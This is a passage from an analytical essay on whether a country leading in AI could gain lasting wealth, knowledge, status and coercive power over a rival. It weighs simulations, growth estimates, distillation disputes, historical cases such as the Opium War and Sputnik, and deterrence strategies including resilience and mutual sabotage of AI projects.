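Sytsma also tested policies that a rival could adopt once the leader's income was five times its own. Under "full-stack denial", the rival restricts the leader's access to advanced computing, supplies and infrastructure. Under "ecosystem containment", it uses technical standards and purchasing rules to keep the leader's AI out of allied and other markets. The table gives the share of 100-fold gaps that each policy prevented within the 20 years.

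| Policy and strength | With an intelligence explosion | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial, weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Full-stack denial, medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Full-stack denial, strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment, strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Despite the name, full-stack denial is input denial, as is ecosystem containment, and neither protects the rival from attack.

The columns differ because of how Sytsma represents the policies. Strong full-stack denial lowers λx, the rate at which a technology lead feeds on itself, by 0.06 and makes several other changes. If the rate is 0.3, lowering it to 0.24 only slows the explosion. Without an explosion, the lead depends on a chain of effects from income to hardware to wider use to better technology, and the policy weakens several of those effects at once.

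Acting early helped more than acting forcefully. With an intelligence explosion, strong full-stack denial prevented about a quarter of the extreme gaps if the rival began early enough, compared with 11.5% if it waited until the gap was fivefold. But an early lead may fade on its own, so a rival that restricts supplies too soon could provoke a trade war needlessly.

The 92.8% figure also rests on the assumption that a country with a fifth of the leader's income can still restrict what the leader buys. China's control of rare earths shows that a country behind in AI can have such leverage. But that leverage would have to last for years while a much richer leader paid for new mines and refineries.

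### How much growth economists expect

Most economists expect a gap far smaller than 100-fold. The White House Council of Economic Advisers collected their estimates in *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (January 2026). The title refers to the period during the Industrial Revolution when industrialising countries pulled away from the rest, and the Council asks whether AI could cause a second divergence.

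Daron Acemoglu, at the low end, expects AI to raise American output by 0.9% to 1.6% over 10 years. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, puts the gain at 1.5%. Cristian Alonso and colleagues give a long-run range of 4.7% to 19.5%, depending on which workers AI replaces, and Iñaki Aldasoro and colleagues give 20% to 45% over 10 years. For comparison, one estimate is that computers and the internet had raised American output by about 14% by 2010. Robin Hanson calculated in 2001 that an economy could grow much faster, by 45% a year, if AI could do every human task.

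The next table shows what the top of each range would do for a leader that starts with 25% of world output, if the rest of the world gained nothing from AI and its output stayed the same.

| Estimate | Rise in the leader's output | Leader's share of world output afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 1.6% over 10 years | 25.3% |
| Alonso and colleagues | 19.5% in the long run | 28.5% |
| Aldasoro and colleagues | 45% over 10 years | 32.6% |
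| Hanson | 45% a year for 10 years | 93% |

These shares are deliberately generous to the leader, since other countries would use AI too. Even so, in every row except Hanson's, the leader falls well short of the half of world output that Davidson's argument requires.

The lower estimates all assume that AI can replace only some human work, so the remaining work limits growth. If a building takes 10 weeks to design and 10 weeks to construct, AI that designs it instantly can at most double the number of buildings a firm completes. In Hanson's economy, machines also do the construction, which removes this bottleneck. Sytsma finds that the need for human workers could slow a widening gap but might not prevent it.

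Some of the disagreement is about what AI will be able to do. The Council of Economic Advisers generally treats AGI as outside its scope, so its lower estimates do not directly contradict Davidson's scenario. But Davidson acknowledges that most economists would not expect a large acceleration even from AGI. Those economists may be underestimating how much of the economy AGI could automate. Davidson's side has to explain, for physical work as well as software, why shortages of energy, land, minerals or human approval would not hold growth back.

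The Council thinks the lowest estimates already look doubtful, because AI investment raised American output at an annual rate of 1.3% in the first half of 2025. But building a data centre adds to output even if using it makes no one more productive. The Council also reports that members of Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains, have grown more than twice as fast as the G7 countries since late 2022. Most of that growth came before the partnership existed, so the partnership can't have caused it.

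The Industrial Revolution put some countries ahead of others for a long time, but over the past 25 years many poorer countries have grown faster than the richest ones. The Council notes that much of the productivity growth of the 1990s came from technology that businesses bought in the 1970s and 1980s. If AI takes even a few years to change how businesses work, a rival whose models are seven months behind could lose little, provided its businesses adopt AI as quickly as the leader's.

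A second divergence might also have the leader and its rival on the same side, with China and the United States both pulling away from the poorest countries but not from each other. According to Nextgov's *Trump policies are helping ensure the US leads in global AI revolution* (2026), the Council's main aim was to document the divide between rich countries that can afford to invest in AI and developing countries that may fall behind.

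### Resilience and the benefits a country keeps

A rival's defences can still affect the gap in wealth by preserving what the rival earns from its own AI. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that countries should care about the net benefit of AI, after subtracting losses from accidents, misuse and social disruption. One such accident would be an AI agent ordering thousands of parts when a factory needs one. A more serious failure could spread through a power grid or communications network.

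Jackson compares developing advanced AI to a sprint and benefiting from it to a marathon that begins at the sprint's finish line. The country that wins the sprint starts to benefit first, but it also incurs the costs first. In Jackson's illustration, a runner-up whose costs are just 5% lower eventually overtakes the winner.

Suppose AI brings each country 100 a year in benefits and the winner suffers 90 a year in damage, leaving it a net benefit of 10. The runner-up starts two years later but suffers 85.5 a year in damage, leaving it 14.5. Its accumulated net benefit passes the winner's about six and a half years after the winner started.

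The result depends heavily on costs being almost as large as benefits. If the winner's costs were only 10 a year, it would keep 90 and the runner-up 90.5, so the runner-up would need more than 360 years to catch up. Jackson says resilience matters less when AI causes little damage. The illustration also assumes that both countries get the same benefits from AI, but a leader whose technology kept improving faster would get larger benefits.

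Jackson mainly addresses accidents and misuse, including failures that spread from other countries, rather than deliberate attacks by a rival. But many of the precautions are the same. Jackson recommends keeping manual controls for essential services, separating important systems from outside networks, and limiting what an AI agent can do without approval. Most of these measures work even if no one knows whether a failure was an accident or an attack. So a rival that prepares its grid for the leader's hackers will also lose less when its own AI fails.

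Preventing AI accidents in the rival's economy probably has little effect on relative wealth unless the accidents become very damaging. In the earlier example, the leader produces 50 of the world's 125 units and the rival produces 20. If accidents would otherwise reduce the rival's output by a tenth, preventing them lowers the leader's share from 40.7% to 40%. The leader can take the same precautions, which would make both countries richer but might hardly change the gap between them.

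## Do knowledge and status behave like wealth?

Wealth, knowledge and status are all positional payoffs, but a leader wins and loses them in different ways. If the leader gives its rival a tenth of its income, it has a tenth less to spend, but if it shows the rival how to prove a theorem, it can still use the theorem. It loses only its exclusive knowledge, and that loss matters much more for a way of breaking codes than for a fact about prime numbers.

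### A discovery that two companies made

In October 2026 AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which had guided research on hard computing problems since 1999. Xu Yue (2026), in China Science Daily, uses switches and rules to explain the problem behind it, called 3-SAT. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and at least one of the three must be in its named position. The task is to find positions for all the switches that satisfy every rule, or show that none exist. Each extra switch doubles the number of possible combinations of positions.

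The hypothesis was that every method needs roughly 2^(*cn*) steps for *n* switches, for some constant *c* above zero. Better methods might lower *c*, but the growth would stay exponential. OpenAI's algorithm replaces the exponent *cn* with one that grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of *n*.

OpenAI announced the result on 26 October, and Anthropic posted its own refutation within about a day. Anthropic (2026) reports in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. Two researchers had posted simpler proofs by 28 October, according to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published an elementary 18-page proof. Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, quotes them as saying they used ChatGPT extensively.

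OpenAI could not have kept this knowledge to itself by staying silent, because Anthropic already had it. It is less clear how long a Chinese laboratory would have needed to acquire it, since both companies are American and have models of similar strength.

OpenAI gained priority by publishing first, and China Science Daily credited it with the result. OpenAI gave up almost nothing of practical value. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm tries every setting on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. A company that found a much cheaper way to train AI would have a stronger reason to hide it. The episode is therefore better evidence that others can rediscover knowledge quickly than that a leader will share it.

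Earlier in the same month as the refutation, OpenAI had released 722 manuscripts solving 372 open problems, according to Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026). Chinese mathematicians could download them as soon as American ones could, but understanding a result can take longer than downloading it. Russell Impagliazzo, who proposed the hypothesis with Ramamohan Paturi, told China Science Daily that OpenAI's first version of the refutation was completely unreadable. He and Paturi joined a team that rewrote it before publication. A leader may keep a head start for as long as others need to understand what it has published.

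A proof is easier to share than the credit for it. In September 2026 OpenAI's AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) describes questions about outside mathematicians' unpublished research, and about whether scientists can safely use a leading laboratory's tools on their own unpublished work. A rival whose scientists use the leader's models would also worry about the second question, because the leader's companies can see what those scientists ask.

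### How long a secret lasts

A secret keeps its relative value until it leaks or someone rediscovers it. Suppose that each month there is a 5% chance of a leak and a 5% chance that the rival makes the discovery itself. The leader can then expect to be the only holder for about 10 months. Perfect security would extend this only to 20 months, because it wouldn't prevent rediscovery.

Others are more likely to rediscover something once they know it is possible. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, although DeepMind had published limited information. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, several laboratories produced their own within months, some with several times less computing power.

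Spillovers also benefit the leader. Epoch AI points out that rich laboratories can copy poorer ones, especially if the poorer ones publish their models. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers have built products on Chinese open models.

### The dispute over distillation

A laboratory that sells access to its model also gives competitors a way to learn from it through distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's outputs. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents, gives an example. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and made 10,750 training examples in two languages, which they used to improve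 one of Alibaba's models.

In September 2026 the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), calls distillation the core of these companies' strategy. It describes a grey market of intermediaries that hide where requests come from, and says the Chinese government probably knew.

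If the agencies are right, knowledge can cross a border very quickly. They say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, and a photograph in DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) shows that Moonshot was presenting K3 at a Shanghai conference by 18 July. Fable 5 was unavailable to everyone for almost three weeks of that period.

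Some of the advisory's details should be read with caution. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models.

China's embassy had dismissed a similar White House accusation in April as "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns*. A US official told Reuters that in private talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials instead defended distillation as a standard technique and were open to acting against theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments. The American agencies also call distillation a legitimate technique in general, but they object that the Chinese companies evaded restrictions and broke the sellers' terms of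 use.

How we classify the gain depends partly on whether this is trade or theft. A customer who pays for answers and learns from them has not harmed the seller as a burglar would. But Anthropic said that three Chinese laboratories had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which is harder to call ordinary trade.

The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has helped narrow the gap. The same US official said Washington considers it the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Kyle Chan, testifying to a House committee in April 2026, took distillation seriously but said it could improve models only to a limited extent, and pointed to original research by Chinese laboratories.

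Anthropic's figures suggest that use of Claude varied widely between companies. Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, notes that DeepSeek accounted for only about 150,000 of 16 million exchanges, too few to matter much for its next model. He estimates that MiniMax and Moonshot together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens (fragments of text). That much data could meaningfully improve a model, but he doubts that it was crucial.

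The reason for doubt is partly technical. The best models now learn many of their skills by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its own successes and failures. A stronger model's answers can't replace those attempts. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026), by a developer at the AI company Zyphra, describes distilled data as mostly a way to get started before reinforcement learning produces the large improvements.

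Epoch AI guesses that distillation reduces a tenfold gap in computing power severalfold without closing it. If distillation tripled what the rival could do with its chips, the leader would still have an effective advantage of more than three to one. The estimate rests on patchy evidence, but it seems more plausible than claims that Chinese progress is mainly copied or that copying hardly matters.

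The advisory recommends that American companies detect suspicious accounts, share information about them, and subtly alter the answers those accounts receive. These measures are mostly input denial, since they withhold the leader's models. Lambert expects them to be much harder to enforce than limits on chips. Keeping its best model private could stop distillation more reliably, so the leader may have to give up the income from selling that model to keep its knowledge scarce.

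### Why status cannot rise for everyone

Status depends on what others believe. Paul, Larson and Wohlforth's *Status in World Politics* (2014) treats it as collective beliefs about a state's rank in things people value, such as wealth, military power and culture. Status can mean belonging to a club, such as the great powers, or ranking high within one.

Rank is a purely positional good. If AI doubled both countries' scientific output, both would know more, but their ranking would not change. Club membership is a little more flexible because the great powers can admit another country, although membership means less as the club grows. Wohlforth argued in 2009 that states compete harder for status when it is unclear who ranks higher. If so, a lead of a few months might cause more rivalry than an indisputable one.

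A country that dislikes its rank can respond in several ways. Deborah Larson and Alexei Shevchenko, in *Status Seekers* (2010), took three of them from social identity theory, which psychologists developed to explain how people react to belonging to a low-ranked group.

| Response | When it is likely to appeal | Possible example in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Imitate the leading countries to join their club | The club seems open to newcomers | Adopt the leading laboratories' methods and safety practices |
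| Compete with the leader in its own field | The leader's rank seems unstable or undeserved | Try to build AGI first |
| Seek rank in another field | The club seems closed but the ranking is stable | Offer the best free models or install the most robots |

The last response can make the contest less zero-sum, because two countries can both be first if they are first at different things. But other countries have to agree that the new field matters. China's open models may be an example, since many of the most popular models on OpenRouter, a service for comparing and using models, are Chinese. Commercial motives could explain this equally well, because a company short of chips has good reason to offer something cheap whether or not its government wants prestige.

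### Sputnik and the Moon landing

The space race included all of these responses. On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union put the first artificial satellite, Sputnik, into orbit. This damaged the American reputation for leading in technology, though it took no wealth from the United States, which remained much richer. That December, an American rocket carrying a satellite exploded on the launch pad on live television.

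Some of the alarm over Sputnik was about security, because the rocket that launched it was also designed to carry a nuclear warhead to America. Perfect missile defences would have removed that danger, but the Soviet Union would still have been first in space.

The United States first copied the achievement by launching a satellite in January 1958. After Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space in April 1961, President John Kennedy asked Vice President Lyndon Johnson to find a space programme "in which we could win". The rocket engineer Wernher von Braun favoured a crewed Moon landing, partly because it would need a rocket about 10 times as powerful as the Soviet Union had, so the existing Soviet lead would count for less. Americans landed in July 1969, after spending about $25 billion on the programme.

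The Soviet Union had secretly tried to land people on the Moon too, but its Moon rocket failed in all four test launches. The Soviet government denied having been in the race and emphasised robotic probes and space stations. Its Luna 16 probe brought back lunar soil in 1970, and it launched the first space station in 1971. These were real achievements, but they did not persuade most people that the Moon landing was unimportant.

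After the Moon landing, the United States and the Soviet Union could share knowledge but not the status of having been first. In 1971 they exchanged small samples of the lunar soil they had collected, so scientists in each country could study both. The Soviet Union will always have launched the first satellite, but by 1969 it had lost its reputation for leading in space. An AI leader could likewise keep the credit for its discoveries long after another country had overtaken it.

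The value of such a reputation is hard to judge. Jonathan Mercer argued in *The Illusion of International Prestige* (2017) that leaders mistake their own pride for other countries' admiration, and that those countries usually discount the achievement. If Mercer is right, the leading country gains less influence from its rank than it expects, though its citizens may still enjoy being first.

### What defences can protect

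A rival that keeps intruders out of its laboratories protects its unpublished results and its claim to priority, but the leader can still make discoveries of its own. Tight security may also slow the rival's research if it hinders scientists from working with colleagues abroad.

Defences can affect status more directly when an attack comes. Many observers expected Kyiv to fall within days of Russia's invasion in February 2022. Ukraine held the city and won wide admiration, while Russia's reputation as a military power suffered. That June the European Union made Ukraine a candidate for membership, though sympathy and strategic interest also influenced the decision.

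A rival that kept its hospitals and power grid working through an AI-driven attack might gain status in a similar way, and the leader might lose some. But this could happen only if the leader attacked. The rival's defences would not stop the leader from earning status by proving theorems or curing diseases.

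## Can greater wealth be turned into the power to coerce?

If a leader grows rich without threatening anyone and later spends the money on weapons, the rival's defences may only have delayed the leader's ability to coerce. Britain's treatment of China in the 19th century is the best-known case of a country turning wealth into coercive power in this way.

### Britain's lead and the treaty with China

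Income per head in Britain passed that of the Yangzi Delta, China's richest region, around 1700, according to *Innovation and the Great Divergence* (Broadberry and Zhai, 2025). The paper attributes the growing gap to innovation, which it defines to include new markets and new ways of organising work as well as new machines. Britain then industrialised, and its share of world manufacturing rose from 1.9% in 1750 to 19.9% in 1860, while China's fell from 32.8% to 19.7%, according to Macmillan's *The Industrial Revolution and the Global Divide*. Figures in Fordham University's *Modern History Sourcebook* show that in the early 1840s Britain mined 34.2 million tonnes of coal a year, 2.7 times as much as France, Germany, Austria and Belgium together.

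Chinese customers wanted few British goods, so British merchants paid for tea and silk with silver until they found they could sell Indian opium in China. In 1839 Chinese officials enforcing a ban on the drug seized and destroyed more than 1,000 tonnes of it, and Britain sent a fleet. Over the next three years Britain used about 19,000 soldiers, sailors and marines and 37 ships against Chinese forces of about 222,000. Fighting killed about 3,100 people on the Chinese side and 87 on the British side, though disease killed many more of the British force.

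In 1842 British ships sailed up the Yangtze, blocked the canal that carried grain to Beijing and prepared to attack Nanjing. In the treaty that followed, China gave up Hong Kong Island, opened five ports to British merchants and promised to pay 21 million silver dollars. Britain won these terms by coercion, since China would have had no reason to agree to them if Britain had been unable to hurt it.

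The Hoover Institution's *The Puzzle of Prosperity* makes a simple case that wealth can be turned into the power to coerce. Rapid industrialisation gave Britain easy victories. In the 1860s China began trying to build the factories it needed to defend itself, but its effort was too little and too late.

Britain's economic lead did not last. *The decline and fall of Britain*, in Works in Progress, reports that American industry was already 50% more productive per worker than Britain's in 1870, and *British Economic Growth and Development* dates America's lead in income per head to the beginning of the 20th century. But Britain kept Hong Kong until 1997. A leader that expects others to catch up has a reason to convert its wealth into coercive power early, because it may keep what it takes long after it has lost the lead.

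### What wealth alone does not explain

China's economy was much larger than Britain's when the First Opium War began. Broadberry, Guan and Li (2018), in *China, Europe, and the Great Divergence*, estimated the output of both countries in 1840. One comparison of these estimates uses purchasing power parity, which allows for China's lower prices, and the other uses the silver exchange rate.

| In 1840 | Britain | China |
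|---|---|---|
| Population | 18 million | 412 million |
| Output per head, in 1990 international dollars | 2,521 | 599 |
| Total output at purchasing power (Britain = 1) | 1 | 5.3 |
| Total output at the silver exchange rate (Britain = 1) | 1 | 3.4 |

One response is that total output is the wrong measure, because a poor country uses most of what it produces to feed its own people. The Strategy Bridge's *The Topography of Geopolitics* describes the political scientist Michael Beckley's attempt to measure what is left over by multiplying total output by output per head. By this measure, China in 1840 was about 1.3 times as powerful as Britain if output is converted at purchasing power parity, but Britain was about twice as powerful as China if it is converted at the exchange rate. Kitchen (2026), in *Methods of National Power Analysis*, warns that numerical rankings can give false confidence,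 and here the ranking depends on which conversion is used.

The exchange rate is probably the better guide to how many weapons a country could buy. In the prices that Broadberry, Guan and Li collected, a pound of iron cost more than three times as much silver in China as in Britain, while food was much cheaper in China. China could feed a large army cheaply, but guns and ships would have been expensive.

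China's government also raised very little money. Interviewed by On Humans in *The Eastern Path to Modernity*, the economic historian Debin Ma estimates that the average Briton paid about 100 times as much tax in silver as the average Chinese person. A Chinese peasant could earn a year's taxes in about two days, compared with 17 to 20 days in Britain. If Ma's first figure is right, the British government collected more than four times as much in total as China's, from a much smaller economy.

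Britain also relied on its earlier conquests in India. The Indian Army supplied nearly 7,000 of the troops, more than the British Army did, and the East India Company controlled opium production in Bengal. Most of the British warships still used sails, so part of the navy's strength predated the Industrial Revolution.

Japan's victory over China in 1895 is even harder to explain by wealth. Macmillan puts Japan's share of world manufacturing at 2.4% in both 1880 and 1900, while China's fell from 12.5% to 6.2%. Japan won with less than half of China's industrial output, after reorganising its army and navy on European lines.

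An AI leader would face similar problems of organisation. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon points out that a brilliant AI design for a drone swarm is useless until someone builds the factories, and that armed forces must then make thousands of decisions about how to use the drones. Extra income pays for this work but does not guarantee that a government will do it well.

### Where nuclear weapons leave room for conversion

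Fearon argues that even a much richer country cannot safely invade a nuclear-armed one. This is a strong objection to the idea that growth alone would let the leader conquer China or the United States.

The objection is weaker for demands like those Britain made in 1842. Britain wanted ports, compensation and a small island, and did not try to conquer China. A nuclear-armed government might not risk its own destruction over concessions of that size, although it would probably take a threat to one of its largest cities much more seriously.

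Fearon accepts that military technology can still decide fights over territory that a nuclear power does not consider vital. One example is a Chinese attack on Taiwan that begins by disabling American forces in the western Pacific. Fearon thinks those forces are already vulnerable to missiles, and a richer attacker could buy more of them. Wealth also keeps its old military value against countries without nuclear weapons or a reliable nuclear ally.

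A rich leader can gain influence over third countries without fighting. In 2023 Honduras switched its recognition from Taiwan to China after, according to Taiwan's government, asking Taiwan for about $2.5 billion in aid. Outbidding a rival this way is positional, but the leader may later ask its new partners to host bases or join an embargo.

### The cost of keeping up

Sytsma leaves open whether an overwhelming economic lead would become military dominance, because that depends on institutions, deterrence and what governments choose to do. We can roughly gauge the danger by the share of its own output that the rival would have to spend on defence.

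Let *r* be the leader's income as a multiple of the rival's, *s* the share of its income that the leader spends on offence, and *x* what the rival must spend to counter each unit of that offence. Then

rival's defence burden = *r* × *s* × *x*

Suppose the rival's income is 100 and the leader's is 500, so *r* is 5. If the leader spends 4% of its income on offence, that is 20. If the rival can counter each unit of that spending with 0.2 units of its own, it must spend 4, which is also 4% of its income.

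The 4% is slightly more than the United States spent on its whole military in 2024, so it is high for offence alone. The value of *x* is a guess, and the table shows how much the results depend on it. The three income ratios come from the earlier simulations of an AI lead.

| Leader's income (rival's = 1) | Leader's offence, as a share of the rival's income | Burden if *x* = 0.05 | Burden if *x* = 0.2 | Burden if *x* = 1 |
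|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 5.2% | 0.3% | 1% | 5.2% |
| 5 | 20% | 1% | 4% | 20% |
| 100 | 400% | 20% | 80% | 400% |

With *x* at 0.2, the rival can afford to keep up when the leader is 1.3 or even five times as rich. It can't when the leader is 100 times as rich, since even Britain at the height of the Second World War spent only about half its output on the war. Sytsma makes a similar comparison for computing hardware. If a leader with 100 times the rival's income invested a tenth of it in hardware, one year's investment would equal everything the rival produced in 10 years.

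If the rival can devote at most 10% of its output to defence, it can keep up until the leader is 12.5 times as rich. A gap that grew steadily from nothing to 100-fold in 20 years would pass that point after about 11 years. By the end, the leader could force the rival to spend its full 10% by spending only 0.5% of its own income.

A more ordinary AI boom would have little effect. The American economy is about 1.6 times the size of China's at market exchange rates, so the burden is 1.3% of Chinese output. If American output rose by 45%, the top of the range in one of the higher estimates for a decade of AI, and China's did not rise at all, the burden would reach only 1.9%. Turning wealth into coercive power by outspending a rival is therefore a serious danger mainly if growth becomes explosive and does not spread.

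### Defences that need not grow with the attack

The calculation assumes that each extra unit of offence requires the same amount of extra defence. This is wrong for a secure second strike, because a rival that can already destroy the leader's largest cities does not need twice as many missiles when the leader buys twice as many tanks. Similarly, manual controls in a power station cost the same whether 10 hackers or 10,000 are trying to break into its computers.

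Russia's economy is less than a tenth of the size of America's at market exchange rates, and it has not tried to match American spending on missile defence. Fearon notes that worries about those defences seem to have contributed to Russia's development of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that avoids them altogether. Fearon also relays a suggestion that countries that fear AI will make the oceans transparent could put missile submarines in large lakes such as Baikal, where enemy vessels can't follow them.

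A rival's second strike depends somewhat on the leader's spending, because a leader 100 times as rich might buy so many sensors and interceptors that the rival would have to add decoys and launchers. But *x* would probably be low, since decoys are cheap.

The rival has to keep repairing its software for as long as the leader keeps looking for flaws. The leader can run more copies of its models to search, and the rival has to find and fix the same flaws first. A repaired flaw stays repaired, but programs keep changing, and each new version may bring new flaws.

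A rival needs both kinds of defence. Suppose its nuclear forces and manual controls cost a fixed 1% of its output, and the defences that must grow have an *x* of 0.05. Its total burden would be 1.3% of output if the leader were 1.3 times as rich, 2% at five times and 21% at 100 times. A burden of 21% is far more manageable than 80%, but it would still be enormous in peacetime.

A rival may also be unable to buy the defence it needs, even if it has the money. For Britain and China in 1840, with *s* at 4% and *x* at 0.2, the formula gives China a burden of about 0.15% of its output. China could easily have afforded that, but it lost because it had no navy that could stop British warships and could not build one in time. Similarly, if only the leader's models can find a certain kind of software flaw, running more copies of the rival's weaker models may not help. The value of *x* would then be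 very high until the rival caught up, whatever the difference in income.

Allies can lower *r*. If the rival and its partners share the cost of defence, *r* becomes the leader's income relative to their combined income. A rival a fifth as rich as the leader would halve its burden by finding an equally rich partner, as long as the two could use the same defences.

### Using force to protect an economic lead

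A country can also turn the power to coerce into wealth, by using threats or sabotage to protect its economic position. The Opium War was partly a case of this. British merchants were profiting from selling opium to China, the Chinese government banned it, and Britain used force to get compensation and better access to Chinese ports.

Britain tried to preserve its industrial lead over the United States with laws rather than force. Until 1824 it forbade skilled workers to emigrate, and until 1843 it restricted exports of machinery. The laws did not work very well. Samuel Slater, who had learned to run a cotton mill in England, left for America in 1789 and helped to build one there from memory. By 1900 the United States had 23.6% of world manufacturing and Britain 18.5%, according to Macmillan.

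Davidson's Forethought essay tentatively concludes that an AI leader could outgrow everyone else only by stopping its technology from spreading. If so, the leader might face the same choice. It could refuse to sell, but if the rival could build its own AI anyway, the leader might be tempted to sabotage the rival's data centres or threaten other countries that supplied the rival.

Sabotage is worth more when economies are growing quickly. An attack that sets the rival's economy back by six months raises the ratio of the leader's output to the rival's by about 1.5% at 3% annual growth, but by 41% if output is doubling every year. The leader might have to repeat the attack, though, because a determined country can rebuild. The Stuxnet worm destroyed about 1,000 of Iran's centrifuges, and Iran soon replaced them.

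Defences can protect the rival's share of wealth in this case. If backup data centres cut the delay from six months to one, the attack would widen the ratio by 6% instead of 41%. Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, suggests hiding and hardening AI facilities so that attacks on them look unlikely to succeed. Mueller also stresses that leaders act on what they believe. A government might attack because it wrongly thought its competitor was about to overtake it, so good defences could help even a rival that was not catching up.

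It may be hard to tell whether a leader is protecting its lead or enforcing safety rules. In the same collection, Miles Brundage proposes that countries agree on standards for advanced AI and enforce them by limiting access to chips, imposing tariffs and, in extreme cases, threatening military action. Brundage argues that this differs from a preemptive strike because the standards would be well defined in advance. But if the leader had helped write the standards, its rival might still suspect that the leader would use them to stay ahead.

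Economic gains that depend on sabotage or threats may appear in statistics as ordinary growth, which makes a lead look more positional than it is. Suppose 15 of the 50 positional points in the earlier example of a mostly positional lead came from sabotaging the rival's industry. The coercive payoff would then be 25 instead of 10, and defences that blocked 80% of it would reduce the lead's value by 20 instead of 8.

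## Does stronger defence still calm a race if it removes only part of the prize?

A country may speed up its AI work because it wants the gains of leading or because it fears what another leader would do to it. Good defences reduce the fear but do little about the wealth and rank the leader would win, so a country could feel quite safe and still have reasons to race. That matters because governments in a race are tempted to skip safety work and attack each other's projects.

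### Two strategies built on resilience

The most direct proposal for calming the race through defence comes from Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. Michael Mazarr, a researcher at RAND, calls the strategy Resilient Equilibrium. It has four elements:

- The United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and show restraint in how they use new AI capabilities.
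- The United States gathers much better intelligence on other countries' AI progress and on who is responsible for attacks.
- It keeps investing in AI so that it does not fall decisively behind.
- It makes its whole society more resilient, with dispersed data centres, stronger cybersecurity and practice in running essential services when systems fail.

Mazarr considers resilience the most important of these and compares it to the Cold War's secure second strike, which left neither side much to gain by attacking first. He concedes that the two governments trust each other too little for promises alone to work. The strategy also assumes that AI will advance gradually.

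If resilience removed every reason to fear falling behind, Mazarr would not need the element about investment. That element could also undo some of the calm that the other elements create, because if each government thinks it has to be slightly ahead to be sure it isn't behind, both will speed up.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also draw on the Cold War. In nuclear strategy, a country rides out an attack if its forces survive and can still respond. Frelinger and Mueller would make the American AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons. They want the United States to avoid disaster and keep its options open however the race goes. They do not offer the strategy as a way to win the race or slow it down.

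A country that followed this advice would be safer during a race, but its competitor would have as much reason as before to seek an economic lead. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, also describes practical problems with protection. The defender pays most of the cost in advance, and an attacker can look for whatever weak point remains. Private companies may resist measures that make them less efficient. But Mueller points out that most measures for protecting AI projects give a country little power to attack, so they should alarm a competitor much less than new weapons would.

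### Sabotage instead of protection

Hendrycks and colleagues expect sabotage to restrain the race. Under what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, any state that bids for AI dominance can expect its rivals to disable the project. The rivals would start by spying. If what they found worried them enough, they could bribe an insider or use hackers to spoil a training run, so that the finished model performs poorly. They could then openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply and, as a last resort, fire missiles at the data centre or threaten other targets.

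Hendrycks and colleagues think MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers, because large AI projects are hard to protect. A buried data centre could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, raise the cost of a project to several hundred billion dollars, and still be vulnerable to insiders and hackers.

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences, since a country that felt safe from retaliation might strike first. Hendrycks and colleagues want data centres to stay vulnerable, so they suggest similar understandings against fortifying large ones. They warn that even rumours of fortification could cause alarm. Mazarr, by contrast, wants to hide, disperse and harden AI facilities. Hardening probably does reassure the owner, but it could frighten a rival that suspects the owner of building a superweapon inside. The disagreement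 is mostly about data centres, since a country could protect its hospitals under either strategy.

In their criticism of MAIM, Mazarr and two RAND colleagues argue that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. They say there is no obvious point at which a project becomes dangerous enough to attack, and that intelligence on a competitor's progress would rarely be good enough to justify a war. A country that reached superintelligence first might also be able to block an attack. Each side would also watch the other so anxiously that a misreading could start a conflict.

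Hendrycks and colleagues have partial answers to these objections. They prefer cyberattacks to missiles, and they propose inspections so that governments don't have to rely on spies. They also say that sabotage can be hard to notice, because training runs are unpredictable even without it. But sabotage can deter a rival from trying again only if the rival knows that someone did it, and letting the rival know brings back the danger of escalation.

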